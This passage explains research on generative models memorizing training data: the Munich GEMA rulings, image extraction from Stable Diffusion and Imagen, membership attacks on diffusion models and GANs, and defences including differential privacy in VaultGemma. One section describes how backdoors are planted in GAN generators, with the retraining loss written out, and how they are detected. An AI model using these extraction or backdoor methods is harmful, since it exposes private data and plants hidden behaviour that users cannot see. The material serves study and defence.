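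The court concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and that this was itself copying under German law. European law allows developers to copy works for analysis, but the court held that this exception did not cover memorized lyrics. It granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, and dismissed a claim about the false attribution of altered lyrics. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court.

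The same court reached a similar decision on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that GEMA entered identical prompts between four and 176 times per song. Suno blamed the matches on GEMA's narrow prompts, an argument similar to Cooper's point about leaks. The court disagreed. It reasoned that the matching music must have come from the model, because the prompts contained the lyrics, title and style but no melody, harmony or rhythm. This ruling is not final either.

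In November 2025, Britain's High Court took the opposite view of a different model, finding that Stable Diffusion does not store its training data and so was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Researchers had already extracted some of that model's training pictures by then. Liu and colleagues suggest the case might have ended differently if the evidence before the court had shown copies in the weights.

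According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges expected Like Company v Google, a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice, to clarify the law. It may not do so. In the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court on 3 November to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on the Hungarian publisher's articles.

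## Photographs recovered from Stable Diffusion

Extraction also works on image generators. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion, more than half of them photographs of recognisable people. They used captions from the training data as prompts and looked for pictures that came out almost the same every time. A hundred is a tiny share of the 160 million images the model was trained on, and the researchers searched where copies were most likely.

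### Finding copies among 175 million pictures

The researchers focused on duplicated images because models memorize these far more often. Comparing 160 million images pixel by pixel would have taken too much computation, so they used CLIP to turn each image into 512 numbers and compared those. They then took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and had Stable Diffusion generate 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all.

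Because each picture starts from fresh random noise, running one prompt 500 times normally gives 500 different pictures. If many of them are nearly identical, the model is probably reproducing a memorized image. Nasr and colleagues flagged a prompt when at least ten of its pictures all matched one another. Plain grey backgrounds caused false matches at first, so they divided each picture into 16 tiles and counted two pictures as a match only if every tile matched its counterpart.

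To confirm a copy, they measured its distance from the training image:

distance(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the colour values of the two pictures, from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values in each. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. With a distance limit of 0.15, the researchers confirmed 94 images. Checking the 1,000 most suspicious pictures by eye brought the total to 109.

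One of these was the Wikipedia portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. Prompting the model with only her name produced almost the same photograph, at a distance of 0.031 from the original. A prompt for a photograph of Barack Obama produced a recognisable likeness, but the researchers did not count it because it matched no particular training image.

The search succeeded for about one caption in 3,200. The rate for an average training image would presumably be far lower, since most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. But the model may have memorized more than the 109 images recovered, because the search covered only about 0.2% of the captions and used one method.

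Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, recovered memorized images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any captions. They partly covered a picture with noise, had the model remove the noise, and repeated this thousands of times. Most pictures kept changing, but some memorized ones came back every time. One run kept producing the same room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 rounds, while the pictures on the wall changed. The room is a template that online shops use to display art. Keeping the captions secret would not fully protect the images. But the method requires control over the generation process, which users of open models have but customers of closed services usually don't.

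### Imagen and unusual images

Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a non-public Google model with 2 billion weights. They used only the 1,000 most duplicated images and recovered 23 of them, or 2.3%. This rate is much higher than Stable Diffusion's, but the two are not directly comparable because the 350,000 captions in the earlier search included many for images with fewer duplicates.

A second test gives a better comparison of Imagen and Stable Diffusion. The researchers tried to recover the images least like the rest of the training data, measured by average distance from their 1,000 nearest neighbours in CLIP embeddings. They recovered three of the 500 most unusual images from Imagen, although each of the three appeared only once in the training data. They recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual images from Stable Diffusion. They think Imagen memorized more because it was larger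 and trained for longer on fewer images, but they could not test these causes separately.

### Controlled experiments on small images

To study the causes, the researchers trained 16 diffusion models on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of its 50,000 images, and generated about a million pictures in total. The simple distance measure did not work on such small images because, for example, all pictures of blue sky are close to one another. The researchers counted a picture as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training image compared with the next-closest training images. By this test, the models reproduced 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

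Removing near-duplicates helped only a little. The researchers deleted 5,275 images and trained a new model, which still reproduced 986 training images. They expect this to work better for large web collections, where they found a much closer link between duplication and copying.

Membership inference was far more successful than extraction. The best test added noise to an image and measured how well the model removed it. A moderate amount of noise worked best, because a model can easily remove very little noise from any image and cannot remove too much from any. With noise at step 100 of 1,000, the test identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. As training improved the quality of a model's pictures, the share of training images the test identified rose from 7% to nearly 100%.

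Someone who already has part of an image can also use the model to recover more of it. The researchers hid the left half of 100 images and had the model fill in each one 5,000 times. They picked the ten best attempts by comparing the model's loss with the loss of a model that had not trained on the image. These attempts were much closer to the original when the image had been in the training data.

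### Diffusion models compared with GANs

Nasr and colleagues also generated about a million pictures from each of seven models that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of training images they found in each model's output and the model's FID, a measure of picture quality (lower is better).

| Model | Family | Training images recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-DDPM | diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
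| DDPM | diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |

At the same picture quality, the best diffusion model leaked twice as many training images as the best GAN. This is consistent with how the two kinds of model learn, since a GAN's generator never trains directly on real images. Diffusion models also leaked more in the membership tests. The researchers add that better models tend to memorize more, but the GAN results only partly support this. DiffBigGAN makes much better pictures than E2GAN but leaked fewer training images.

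GANs and diffusion models also tended to memorize the same images. A separate StyleGAN reproduced 361 images, and 244 of them were among the 1,280 from the diffusion models. Chance would have produced an overlap of about ten. Some images are evidently easier to memorize than others, whatever the type of model.

### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give the exact solution for a diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss, which, as noted earlier, would only copy its training images. For a noisy canvas xₜ, the best guess at the clean image underneath is a weighted average of all the training images yᵢ:

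best guess = Σ wᵢ · yᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp( −‖xₜ − √ᾱₜ · yᵢ‖² / (2(1 − ᾱₜ)) )

The weights wᵢ add up to one, and 1 − ᾱₜ is the amount of noise. Suppose there are only two training images, and the squared distance in the formula is 1 smaller for the first. When the amount of noise is 0.9, the first image has a weight of about 64%, so the best guess is a blurry mixture. At 0.1, its weight is 99.3%, and at 0.01 the second image has almost no weight. Each generated picture therefore ends as a copy of one training image. An image with 100 copies in the dataset counts 100 times in the sum, so more of the random starting points end at that image.

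Real models usually fall well short of this solution. Gu and colleagues trained a widely used diffusion model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and found no copies among 10,000 generated pictures. This is consistent with the 301 images in the table, which amount to about three in every 10,000 pictures. The two studies also used different tests for a copy. When Gu and colleagues reduced the dataset to 1,000 images and trained for ten times as long as usual, more than 90% of the generated pictures were copies.

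Labels had a surprisingly large effect on copying. With random labels, more than 65% of the output images were copies, even with all 50,000 images in the training data. This is probably because a label shared by only a few images narrows the model's output to those images, and a distinctive caption could do the same. Sharma and Martiniani cite earlier research in which models that use captions copied far more often than models without them. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) attributes the copying to the numbers that the text encoder produces from a prompt.

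### Training time and the size of the dataset

Small datasets are riskier partly because memorization starts sooner. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. With 4 million weights, a model made good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs it had. The time at which it began to copy them was proportional to the size of the dataset:

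steps before copying begins ≈ 300 × number of training images

By this formula, a model trained on 1,000 photographs starts copying them after about 300,000 steps, and one trained on 10,000 starts after about 3 million. A developer can avoid copying by stopping after the model makes good pictures but before it starts to copy. With fewer than about 330 photographs, the formula predicts no such interval. Larger models reached both points sooner.

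Larger datasets still postponed copying when the researchers used every photograph in every training step, so the delay is not simply due to the model training on each photograph less often. They attribute it to the order in which a network learns: first the smooth patterns that hold for faces in general, and only much later the sharp irregularities around individual photographs.

This helps explain why Stable Diffusion copies so little of its training data. But the largest model Bonnaire and colleagues tested had 16 million weights, less than a fiftieth as many as Stable Diffusion, so the factor of 300 does not apply to it. The formula also describes a dataset as a whole, and a model can memorize a heavily duplicated image much earlier than the rest.

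### Which images a model memorizes first

Researchers had disagreed about whether a model memorizes unusual or typical examples first. Unusual examples still have a high loss after the model has learned the general patterns, so they dominate the later gradients and might be memorized first. But the model also learns the features of typical examples from many other examples, which might lead it to memorize the typical ones first.

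Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues found evidence for the second view in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026). They trained models on 20,000 artificial strings, built by rules that combined small parts into larger ones. Some rules were much more common than others, so the researchers could calculate how typical each string was. Although every string appeared only once, the models reproduced the typical ones earlier. The researchers found the same result with 10,000 photographs of celebrities, estimating typicality from 40 labels such as "bald".

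Parts of the strings were memorized before whole strings were. To measure this, the researchers subtracted the overlap that would occur by chance:

λ = (P_model − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance)

P_model is the share of generated parts that also appear in the training data, and P_chance is the share expected from a model that follows the rules without copying. If these were 60% and 20%, λ would be 0.5. In the models studied, λ rose before they reproduced any complete string, so a test that looks only for whole copies can miss the first stage of memorization. At about the same time, the models began to overuse common features, which the researchers link to the blandness people call "slop".

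Nasr and colleagues recovered three unusual images from Imagen, which shows that a model can memorize such images. They did not test typical images that appeared only once, so their result does not show that models memorize unusual images first, and it does not necessarily conflict with these findings. They also found that very unusual images were the most exposed to membership inference. A patient with a rare condition could therefore be easy to identify as part of a training set even if the model never reproduces the scan.

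### Personal models and video

Many people fine-tune an image generator on a few pictures of a person, an object or an artist's work, then publish the fine-tuned model on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025) tried to recover those pictures. Their method compares the fine-tuned model with the original and exaggerates the difference, which steers the output towards what fine-tuning added. They then group similar images and keep the most central one in each group.

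They tested two common fine-tuning techniques. DreamBooth changes most of the model's weights, while LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows the share of fine-tuning pictures they recovered at a strict and a looser similarity threshold.

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Technique | Recovered, strict | Recovered, looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paintings by one artist | DreamBooth | 6% | 22% |
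| Ten paintings by one artist | LoRA | 1% | 5% |
| Four to six photographs of one object | DreamBooth | 25% | 45% |
| Four to six photographs of one object | LoRA | 4% | 18% |
| Models published online | DreamBooth | 13% | 38% |
| Models published online | LoRA | 2% | 11% |

The paper's summary gives about 20% "in most cases", which fits the looser threshold better than the strict one. The last two rows come from only ten models, and the attack normally assumes the attacker knows the caption used in fine-tuning. Even so, 25% of four to six photographs is about one per model, a far higher rate than for Stable Diffusion's original training data. An artist could use the same method to gather evidence that someone had fine-tuned a model on their paintings without permission.

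Such a small set is hard to protect because it has few pictures to remove and the model has to learn their details to be useful. The researchers tried altering the pictures during training. In a test on four artists, covering random patches of each picture reduced recovery from 35% to 8% by the looser measure, and stronger random changes reduced it to 3%. But this also made most of the models' output unusable.

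Video generators need a different test for memorization. According to *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024), an earlier measure counted a video as memorized only if every frame matched a training video in both content and motion. That measure misses a new video with one copied frame, although a single frame can be enough to expose someone. Video models that also train on still images could reproduce those images too.

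### Detecting and preventing copies

Blocking particular words is an unreliable way to stop copying. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, banned prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid reproducing a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, but other prompts could still produce it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, instead measure how strongly a prompt influences the picture. At each step, the model estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it:

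d = average over steps of ‖ε̂(xₜ, prompt) − ε̂(xₜ, no prompt)‖

A memorized prompt steers generation towards the same image whatever random noise it starts from, so the model's noise predictions with and without the prompt differ by an unusually large amount. Wen and colleagues tested whether this difference could identify memorized prompts, using 500 prompts known to produce copies from Stable Diffusion and 2,000 others. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, measuring it for one step of one image detected 76% of the memorized prompts and took 0.2 seconds. Measuring it over ten steps detected 94% and took 1.9 seconds. Generating 16 images per prompt and comparing them, as in the original extraction study, detected at most 52% and took about 40 seconds.

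If copies are rare in ordinary use, most flagged pictures would be false alarms, as with the backdoor scanner discussed earlier. A service could therefore adjust them instead of refusing the prompts.

Wen and colleagues tested an adjustment that changes the numbers representing the prompt until d falls, which takes up to six seconds. They can also show which words contribute most to the copying, so the user can rephrase the prompt. Alternatively, a developer can skip examples with a high d during training. This lengthened training by about 10%, from nine hours to ten in one fine-tuning run.

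Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, correct the picture while the model is generating it. They first record how much the canvas normally changes at each step, using 50 ordinary prompts. If a later picture changes by an abnormal amount, the software pulls it back into the normal range and continues without starting again. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this eliminated copies for the known memorized prompts, judged by an automatic similarity score. They also measured how long several methods took per picture:

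| Method | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|
| No protection | 1.744 |
| Add random words to the prompt | 1.753 |
| Correct the canvas during generation (Huang and colleagues) | 1.757 |
| Adjust the prompt's numbers (Wen and colleagues) | 2.466 |
| Reduce attention to the words that cause copying | 2.882 |
| Change how strongly the prompt guides the picture | 3.426 |
| Search for better starting noise | 50.469 |

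Adding random words took the least computation, but it made the pictures noticeably worse. A newer approach, in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026), suppresses memorization in a small part of the network.

Huang and colleagues tested detection only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, all released in 2022, so the same signals may not work as well on newer designs. The tests also used prompts already known to produce copies, and a filter that catches all of those could still miss others. As with text, anyone who has a published model's weights can run the model without the filter.

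Developers of open models therefore have to prevent memorization during training, by removing near-duplicates and ending training before the model starts copying images. They can measure any remaining memorization by adding pictures of random noise to the training data and testing afterwards how well the model has memorized them. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, some of these pictures reached the test's maximum score after appearing in the data only twice. Nasr and colleagues also tried to train with differential privacy, but training failed even with very weak protection.

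## GANs: membership leaks and backdoored generators

In a GAN, only the discriminator, not the generator, trains directly on real examples. Anyone who obtains the discriminator can often work out which records were in the training set. When that set is small, the generated records alone may be enough. This matters most for hospitals and other organisations that make synthetic records from confidential ones and share them as if they were anonymous. A generator can also contain a backdoor, which is a hidden response to one chosen input. Researchers have planted such backdoors by altering the training process or the finished model, but have had little success with poisoned data.

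### What an overfitted discriminator reveals

The ideal discriminator's score depends only on how common an example is among real examples compared with generated ones. Once the generator has matched the real population, every plausible record should score 0.5, whether or not it was in the training set. An overfitted discriminator has also learned the peculiarities of its training examples. Suppose it gives one patient's record 0.9 and a similar patient's record 0.3. These scores imply that the first record is nine times as common among real examples as among generated ones (0.9/0.1), and the second less than half as common (0.3/0.7). If both patients are equally typical of the population, the most likely explanation is that only the first was in the training data.

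Training on a finite dataset pushes the discriminator to memorise it. The generator almost never produces an exact copy of a training example, so the discriminator could do best by scoring each training example 1 and everything else 0. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that fully optimising the discriminator on a finite dataset would cause overfitting. Alternating between discriminator and generator updates delays the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack*, Shateri, Messina and colleagues (2023) tracked a GAN as it learned to generate handwritten digits. After about 100 passes through the data, the discriminator gave similar scores to training images, unseen real images and generated images. Several hundred passes later, only the training images still scored high.

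### LOGAN

Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *LOGAN*, turned this into the first membership inference attack on generative models. The attacker has a pool of records, suspects that some of them were in the training set, and knows how many records that set contained. With access to the whole model, the attack takes three steps:

1. Run every record in the pool through the discriminator.
2. Sort the records by score.
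3. Take the top n as the training set, where n is its known size.

An attacker who can only collect the model's output trains a second GAN on that output and uses its discriminator instead. The researchers tested both versions on photographs of faces, the small pictures of objects in CIFAR-10, and retina scans from people screened for diabetic eye disease. The table shows the share of the training set that the best attacks identified.

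| Attacker's access | Faces | Objects | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Output only | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Output, plus 30% of the records already labelled as in or out | 60% | 58% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The retina results probably overstate the leak. Hayes and colleagues trained that GAN on the scans with moderate to severe disease, so the remaining scans showed mild disease or none. An attack could score well partly by recognising the disease, rather than by detecting whether a particular scan was used in training. The face and object models in the table don't have this problem because they were trained on random tenths of their datasets.

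The attack is also less reliable when the pool includes more people who weren't in the training data. Suppose a GAN was trained on 1,000 patients, and 80% of them and 2% of everyone else get a high score. In a pool of 10,000 people that includes all the patients, an attacker who flags the high scores flags 800 patients and 180 others, so about 82% of the people flagged were in the training data. In a pool of a million, the same test flags the same 800 patients and about 20,000 others, so fewer than 4% were.

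Looking at the generated images does not reliably rule out the attack. Shateri and colleagues trained three GANs, each with a different discriminator, on a tenth of the handwritten digits and ran the LOGAN attack on all three. They also divided the average distance from an unseen real image to its nearest training image by the average for generated images. A ratio above 1 means the generated images are suspiciously close to the training data.

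| Discriminator | Average score gap, training minus unseen images | Overlap of the two sets of scores | Distance ratio | Training images identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 60% |
| Strong | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mild | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 32% |

In the second row, the generated digits were no closer to the training images than unseen real digits were, but the attack still found more than half of the training set. Even with the mild discriminator, the attack found three times as many training images as guessing would, although the average gap in scores was only 0.03. This is possible because the highest scores can belong mostly to training images even when the two sets of scores have almost the same average.

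Shateri and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the overlap of the scores, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

ρ = ∫ √(p_in(s) × p_out(s)) ds

Here p_in and p_out are the distributions of the score s for training images and other images. The coefficient ρ is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. In a pool with equal numbers of training and other images, any attack based on the scores has an error rate of at least ½(1 − √(1 − ρ²)), which is 7% for ρ = 0.50 and 24% for ρ = 0.86.

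### GAN-Leaks: attacking the generator alone

Developers normally discard the discriminator after training, because they don't need it to make pictures. In *GAN-Leaks*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) devised an attack that needs only the generator or its output. They assumed that a generator can reproduce its training records more closely than other records.

The attacker looks for the generated record closest to the target record x, as thoroughly as their access allows. An attacker with a batch of generated records takes the nearest one. One who can choose the generator's random inputs can keep trying new ones to improve the match, and one who has the weights can use gradients to find the best input much faster.

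The remaining distance is misleading by itself, because any generator reproduces a plain face more easily than one with a hat and a patterned background. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a reference GAN, which they train on similar data that does not include the target:

corrected distance = distance to the best match from the target GAN − distance to the best match from the reference GAN

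In an invented example, the target GAN's closest image is at a distance of 0.20 from a plain portrait and 0.35 from a busy one, so the plain portrait looks more likely to be a training image. The reference GAN's closest images are at distances of 0.21 and 0.50. Subtracting these from the target's distances gives −0.01 and −0.15, so the busy portrait now looks more likely to be the training image. When the attacker had the generator's weights, this correction raised the attack's score on a face generator from 0.59 to 0.68.

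The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The next table shows the results for a GAN trained on intensive-care patient records. The last column gives the results of the LOGAN attack, which Chen and colleagues ran for comparison.

| Patients in the training set | Synthetic records only | Generator's weights | Discriminator |
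|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 8,192 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

When a GAN is trained on a few hundred patients, someone who has only the synthetic records can separate patients in the training set from others almost perfectly. When it is trained on 8,192, that attack is not much better than guessing, but someone with access to the discriminator can still identify nearly all the patients in the training set. Face generators followed the same pattern. The attack that used only generated pictures, with no correction, scored 0.99 for a GAN trained on 512 photographs and 0.51 for one trained on 20,000.

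The design of the GAN matters too. When the attacker had only the synthetic records, the attack scored just 0.58 against MedGAN, a GAN built for health records, trained on 512 patients. These designs are all old, so a hospital can't use the numbers to work out how many patients would be enough for a current model. Chen and colleagues considered training sets of fewer than 10,000 records especially risky, and medical datasets are often that small.

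An AUC near 0.5 can also hide a serious leak for a few people. If an attack identified 1% of the training records with certainty and guessed at the rest, its AUC would be only 0.505 (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5). Patients with unusual records are most likely to be in that 1%, since unusual images were most exposed in the tests on diffusion models.

### Defences for GANs

The simplest precaution is to delete the discriminator or keep it private. This also applies to some diffusion models, because some developers now add a discriminator to make them faster, as Microsoft's engineers did for *Mage-Flow*. If it trains on real pictures, this discriminator could overfit to them in the same way, and users don't need it.

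Hayes and colleagues tried several changes to training. One method of rescaling the weights made almost no difference. Dropout, which switches off random connections during training, reduced the attack's lead over guessing from 52 to 23 percentage points on photographs of 500 people, but only from 89 to 70 on photographs of ten. It also slowed training considerably. Differential privacy stopped the attack at a strict setting, but the pictures were very bad at any setting the researchers considered acceptably private. Chen and colleagues added much weaker noise, which kept the pictures good but made training take ten times as long. The attack that used the generator's weights still worked, though its score fell from 0.68 to 0.59.

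Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020) later tried to build the defence into the GAN. Their method, *PrivGAN*, splits the training data into parts and trains a separate generator and discriminator on each. Another network learns to identify which generator made a picture, and the generators learn to prevent this. A generator that copied details found only in its own part of the data would be easy to identify, so training discourages copying. Mukherjee and colleagues report protection against several attacks with negligible loss of usefulness.

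Shateri and colleagues object that splitting the data does not suit small datasets, which are the ones that most need protection. Their own method changes what the generator aims for. An ordinary generator tries to push the discriminator's score for its pictures as high as possible, while theirs tries to make the discriminator as uncertain as possible, by maximising

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

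where p is the score. This is largest at p = 0.5. They report that the change brings known attacks down to about the level of guessing, with a small loss of quality. Unlike differential privacy, however, neither method gives a guarantee against an attack that nobody has tried yet.

### Backdoored generators

A GAN's only input is a list of random numbers, so the trigger for a backdoor has to be a particular list. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) studied generators that make normal pictures from almost every list but make a picture the attacker chose when given the trigger.

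Ordinary poisoning, which adds the unwanted pictures to the training data, was tried first and worked badly. The generator reproduced the pictures reasonably well only when they made up at least 10% of the data, and that share destabilised training. In theory, they would then also appear in about one in ten ordinary outputs, where anyone would notice. The training data of such a GAN contain pictures but not the random numbers the generator takes as input, so a poisoner cannot tie a picture to a secret input. Models that take text prompts are open to this because captions in their training data link text to pictures, and Nightshade exploits that link.

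An attacker who controls the training process, or who can alter a finished generator, can make the link directly. One of the attacks retrains a clean generator G into a backdoored one, G′, with this loss:

loss = average of ‖G′(z) − G(z)‖² + λ × ‖G′(z_trigger) − x_target‖²

The first term keeps ordinary pictures the same, the second ties the secret input to the hidden picture, and λ sets the balance between them. This attack needs neither the original training data nor much computation. Training StyleGAN, a well-known face generator, took more than 41 days on one processor. Rawat and colleagues hid a stop sign in it in less than a day, using a related method that adds weights to the network. The colour values of its ordinary faces changed by just over 2% on average.

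Such a backdoor almost never activates by accident. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a generator that takes 128 random numbers and produces its hidden picture whenever all of them are positive, which would happen about once in 3 × 10³⁸ pictures. The attacker therefore has to control the input or predict the random numbers, for instance because the victim runs sample code that always starts with the same numbers. Rawat and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of an offensive picture could force a company to withdraw a product. That danger is much smaller than the danger of a backdoor in a coding agent, which text on a web page might trigger. Rawat and colleagues also mention a worse case, in which a generator of supposedly anonymous data outputs real personal information when it receives the secret input.

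They proposed several checks, and which of them works depends on what the attacker changed:

| What the attacker changed | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Generate many pictures and look for odd ones |
| Training process | Search for an input that produces a suspected picture |
| Finished generator, by retraining it | The same search |
| Finished generator, by adding a separate path | Inspect the network's structure |
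| Finished generator, by adding weights | Look for unusual blocks of zeros in the weights |

Sampling usually failed to reveal the backdoor when the attacker had altered training or the model. For most of the backdoored generators, a million sampled pictures included none closer to the hidden picture than a clean generator would produce. Another method searches for an input whose output resembles a given picture as closely as possible. This search found most of the backdoors from altered or repeated training, but the defender needs some idea of what the hidden picture shows. In the StyleGAN case, the added weights looked normal, so the search was apparently the only way to find the stop sign.

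A user who can only request pictures cannot inspect the network. A user who has the weights can inspect it, and can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it, by training the generator further on its own normal output. Networks tend to lose behaviour that training no longer reinforces, so the hidden response may fade.

### Synthetic patient records

Diffusion models now do most image generation, but researchers still use GANs to make synthetic medical images and tables, which organisations often treat as anonymous. Slashdot's *AI-generated Medical Data Can Sidestep Usual Ethics Review, Universities Say* relays a 2025 *Nature* report that researchers at some institutions in Canada, the United States and Italy experiment on AI-generated patient data without permission from an ethics board. Synthetic data is attractive partly because it speeds up research. Healthcare Innovation's *Washington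 University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data* reports that researchers at the university, in St. Louis, don't need approval for each new study when they use a commercial tool for synthetic records.

Recent work gives reasons to test this assumption for each dataset. The relevant attacks need only the published table. *Risk In Context* (2025) describes some that compare how densely synthetic records and records from a reference dataset cluster around a person's record. In an invented example, 12 of 10,000 synthetic records closely resemble one patient's, compared with 3 of 10,000 real records from elsewhere. The generator is making four times as many such records as expected, which suggests that it trained on that patient's record, even if none of the 12 is a copy. Like the reference GAN in *GAN-Leaks*, the reference data help correct for common types of record, which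 would be dense in both sets.

Many privacy claims rest on weaker evidence. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) observes that people often use similarity measures to argue that synthetic tables are safe, without attempting an attack. In its tests of nine kinds of generator on 57 datasets, no single attack was consistently the best. A hospital that tries one attack and sees it fail has only weak evidence that its synthetic data is safe, and should try several.

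Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model may not reduce leaks, since diffusion models leaked more than GANs in the earlier comparison on images. Most hospital databases consist of linked tables, such as one of patients and another of their visits. The main test on linked tables was MIDST, a 2025 competition that used a diffusion model. *Finding Connections* (2026) describes attacks on such data as still relatively unexplored.

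The legal position is also unsettled. PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data in health-related research* reports that developers and regulators question how far synthetic records made from real patients remain personal data and so fall under data protection law. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) cites a report in which the US standards agency NIST treats a successful membership attack as a breach of confidentiality. *Governance considerations for the use of synthetic data* (Warren, 2024), written for Britain's National Health Service, advises careful legal and ethical review when organisations create, disclose or use synthetic records. Such review is better than a general exemption, because a synthetic table made from 500 patients can expose nearly all of them, while one made from 50,000 may expose very few.

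## A language model trained to limit the influence of any one record

Most of the defences described so far target known attacks, so a new attack may get around them. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of training, whatever the attacker does. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, pretrained entirely under such a limit. Google found no memorized text when it tested the model, but VaultGemma answers far fewer factual questions correctly than an ordinary model of its size. Its guarantee also stops giving meaningful protection once an attacker plants more than about a dozen passages in the training data.

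### What epsilon and delta promise

Imagine training a model twice, on two datasets that differ in a single record. Training is partly random, so each dataset could lead to many different models. Differential privacy requires the two sets of possibilities to be nearly the same. In the definition that Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) give in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set of outcomes O,

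Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can raise the probability of any outcome, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so one record can make an outcome at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely, apart from δ.

The same limit applies to anything an attacker can infer from the model. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a certain passage was in the training data. After studying VaultGemma with unlimited computing power, they could justify raising that estimate to at most about 0.7%. An attacker who started at 50% could get to 88%, so an ε of 2 is not especially strict.

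### The training step

Google used a method called DP-SGD, which changes how each training step uses the gradients:

1. Pick a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of selection.
2. Calculate each example's gradient separately.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
4. Add up the gradients, then add random noise to the total for every weight.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

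As a formula:

new weights = old weights − step size × (1/B) × ( Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC × z )

Here B is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient of one example, and z is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, one for each weight. The noise level σ was 0.614 for VaultGemma. The cap keeps an unusual example from dominating a step, and the noise hides whether the example was in the batch. Without the noise, the cap gives no guarantee. Software calculates ε and δ for the whole run from the noise level, the number of steps and each example's chance of being selected for a batch.

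### Why noise demands large batches

Training adds noise once per batch, so a larger batch spreads it over more examples. In VaultGemma, the noise across a billion weights has a combined length of about 19,000 C (0.614 × √1,000,000,000). A batch of 1,000 examples could contribute at most 1,000 C, if all the gradients pointed the same way. VaultGemma's average batch had 517,989 examples, which could contribute up to about 518,000 C. The actual signal is weaker because real gradients partly cancel.

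Each extra weight also adds noise, which favours smaller models. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained private models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They found that the best size for a given amount of computation is usually at least ten times smaller than without privacy, and that a private model should typically process 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight, compared with the usual recommendation of 20. More computation eventually stops helping unless the developer also collects more data or accepts a larger ε.

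VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 training steps, or roughly 53,000 tokens per weight. This took about four passes through its 13 trillion tokens of training data. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report that they spread each batch over 2,048 chips. Each chip processed four examples at a time and repeated this 64 times before a single update. The researchers limited each example to 1,024 tokens to make larger batches possible.

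### One sequence, not one person

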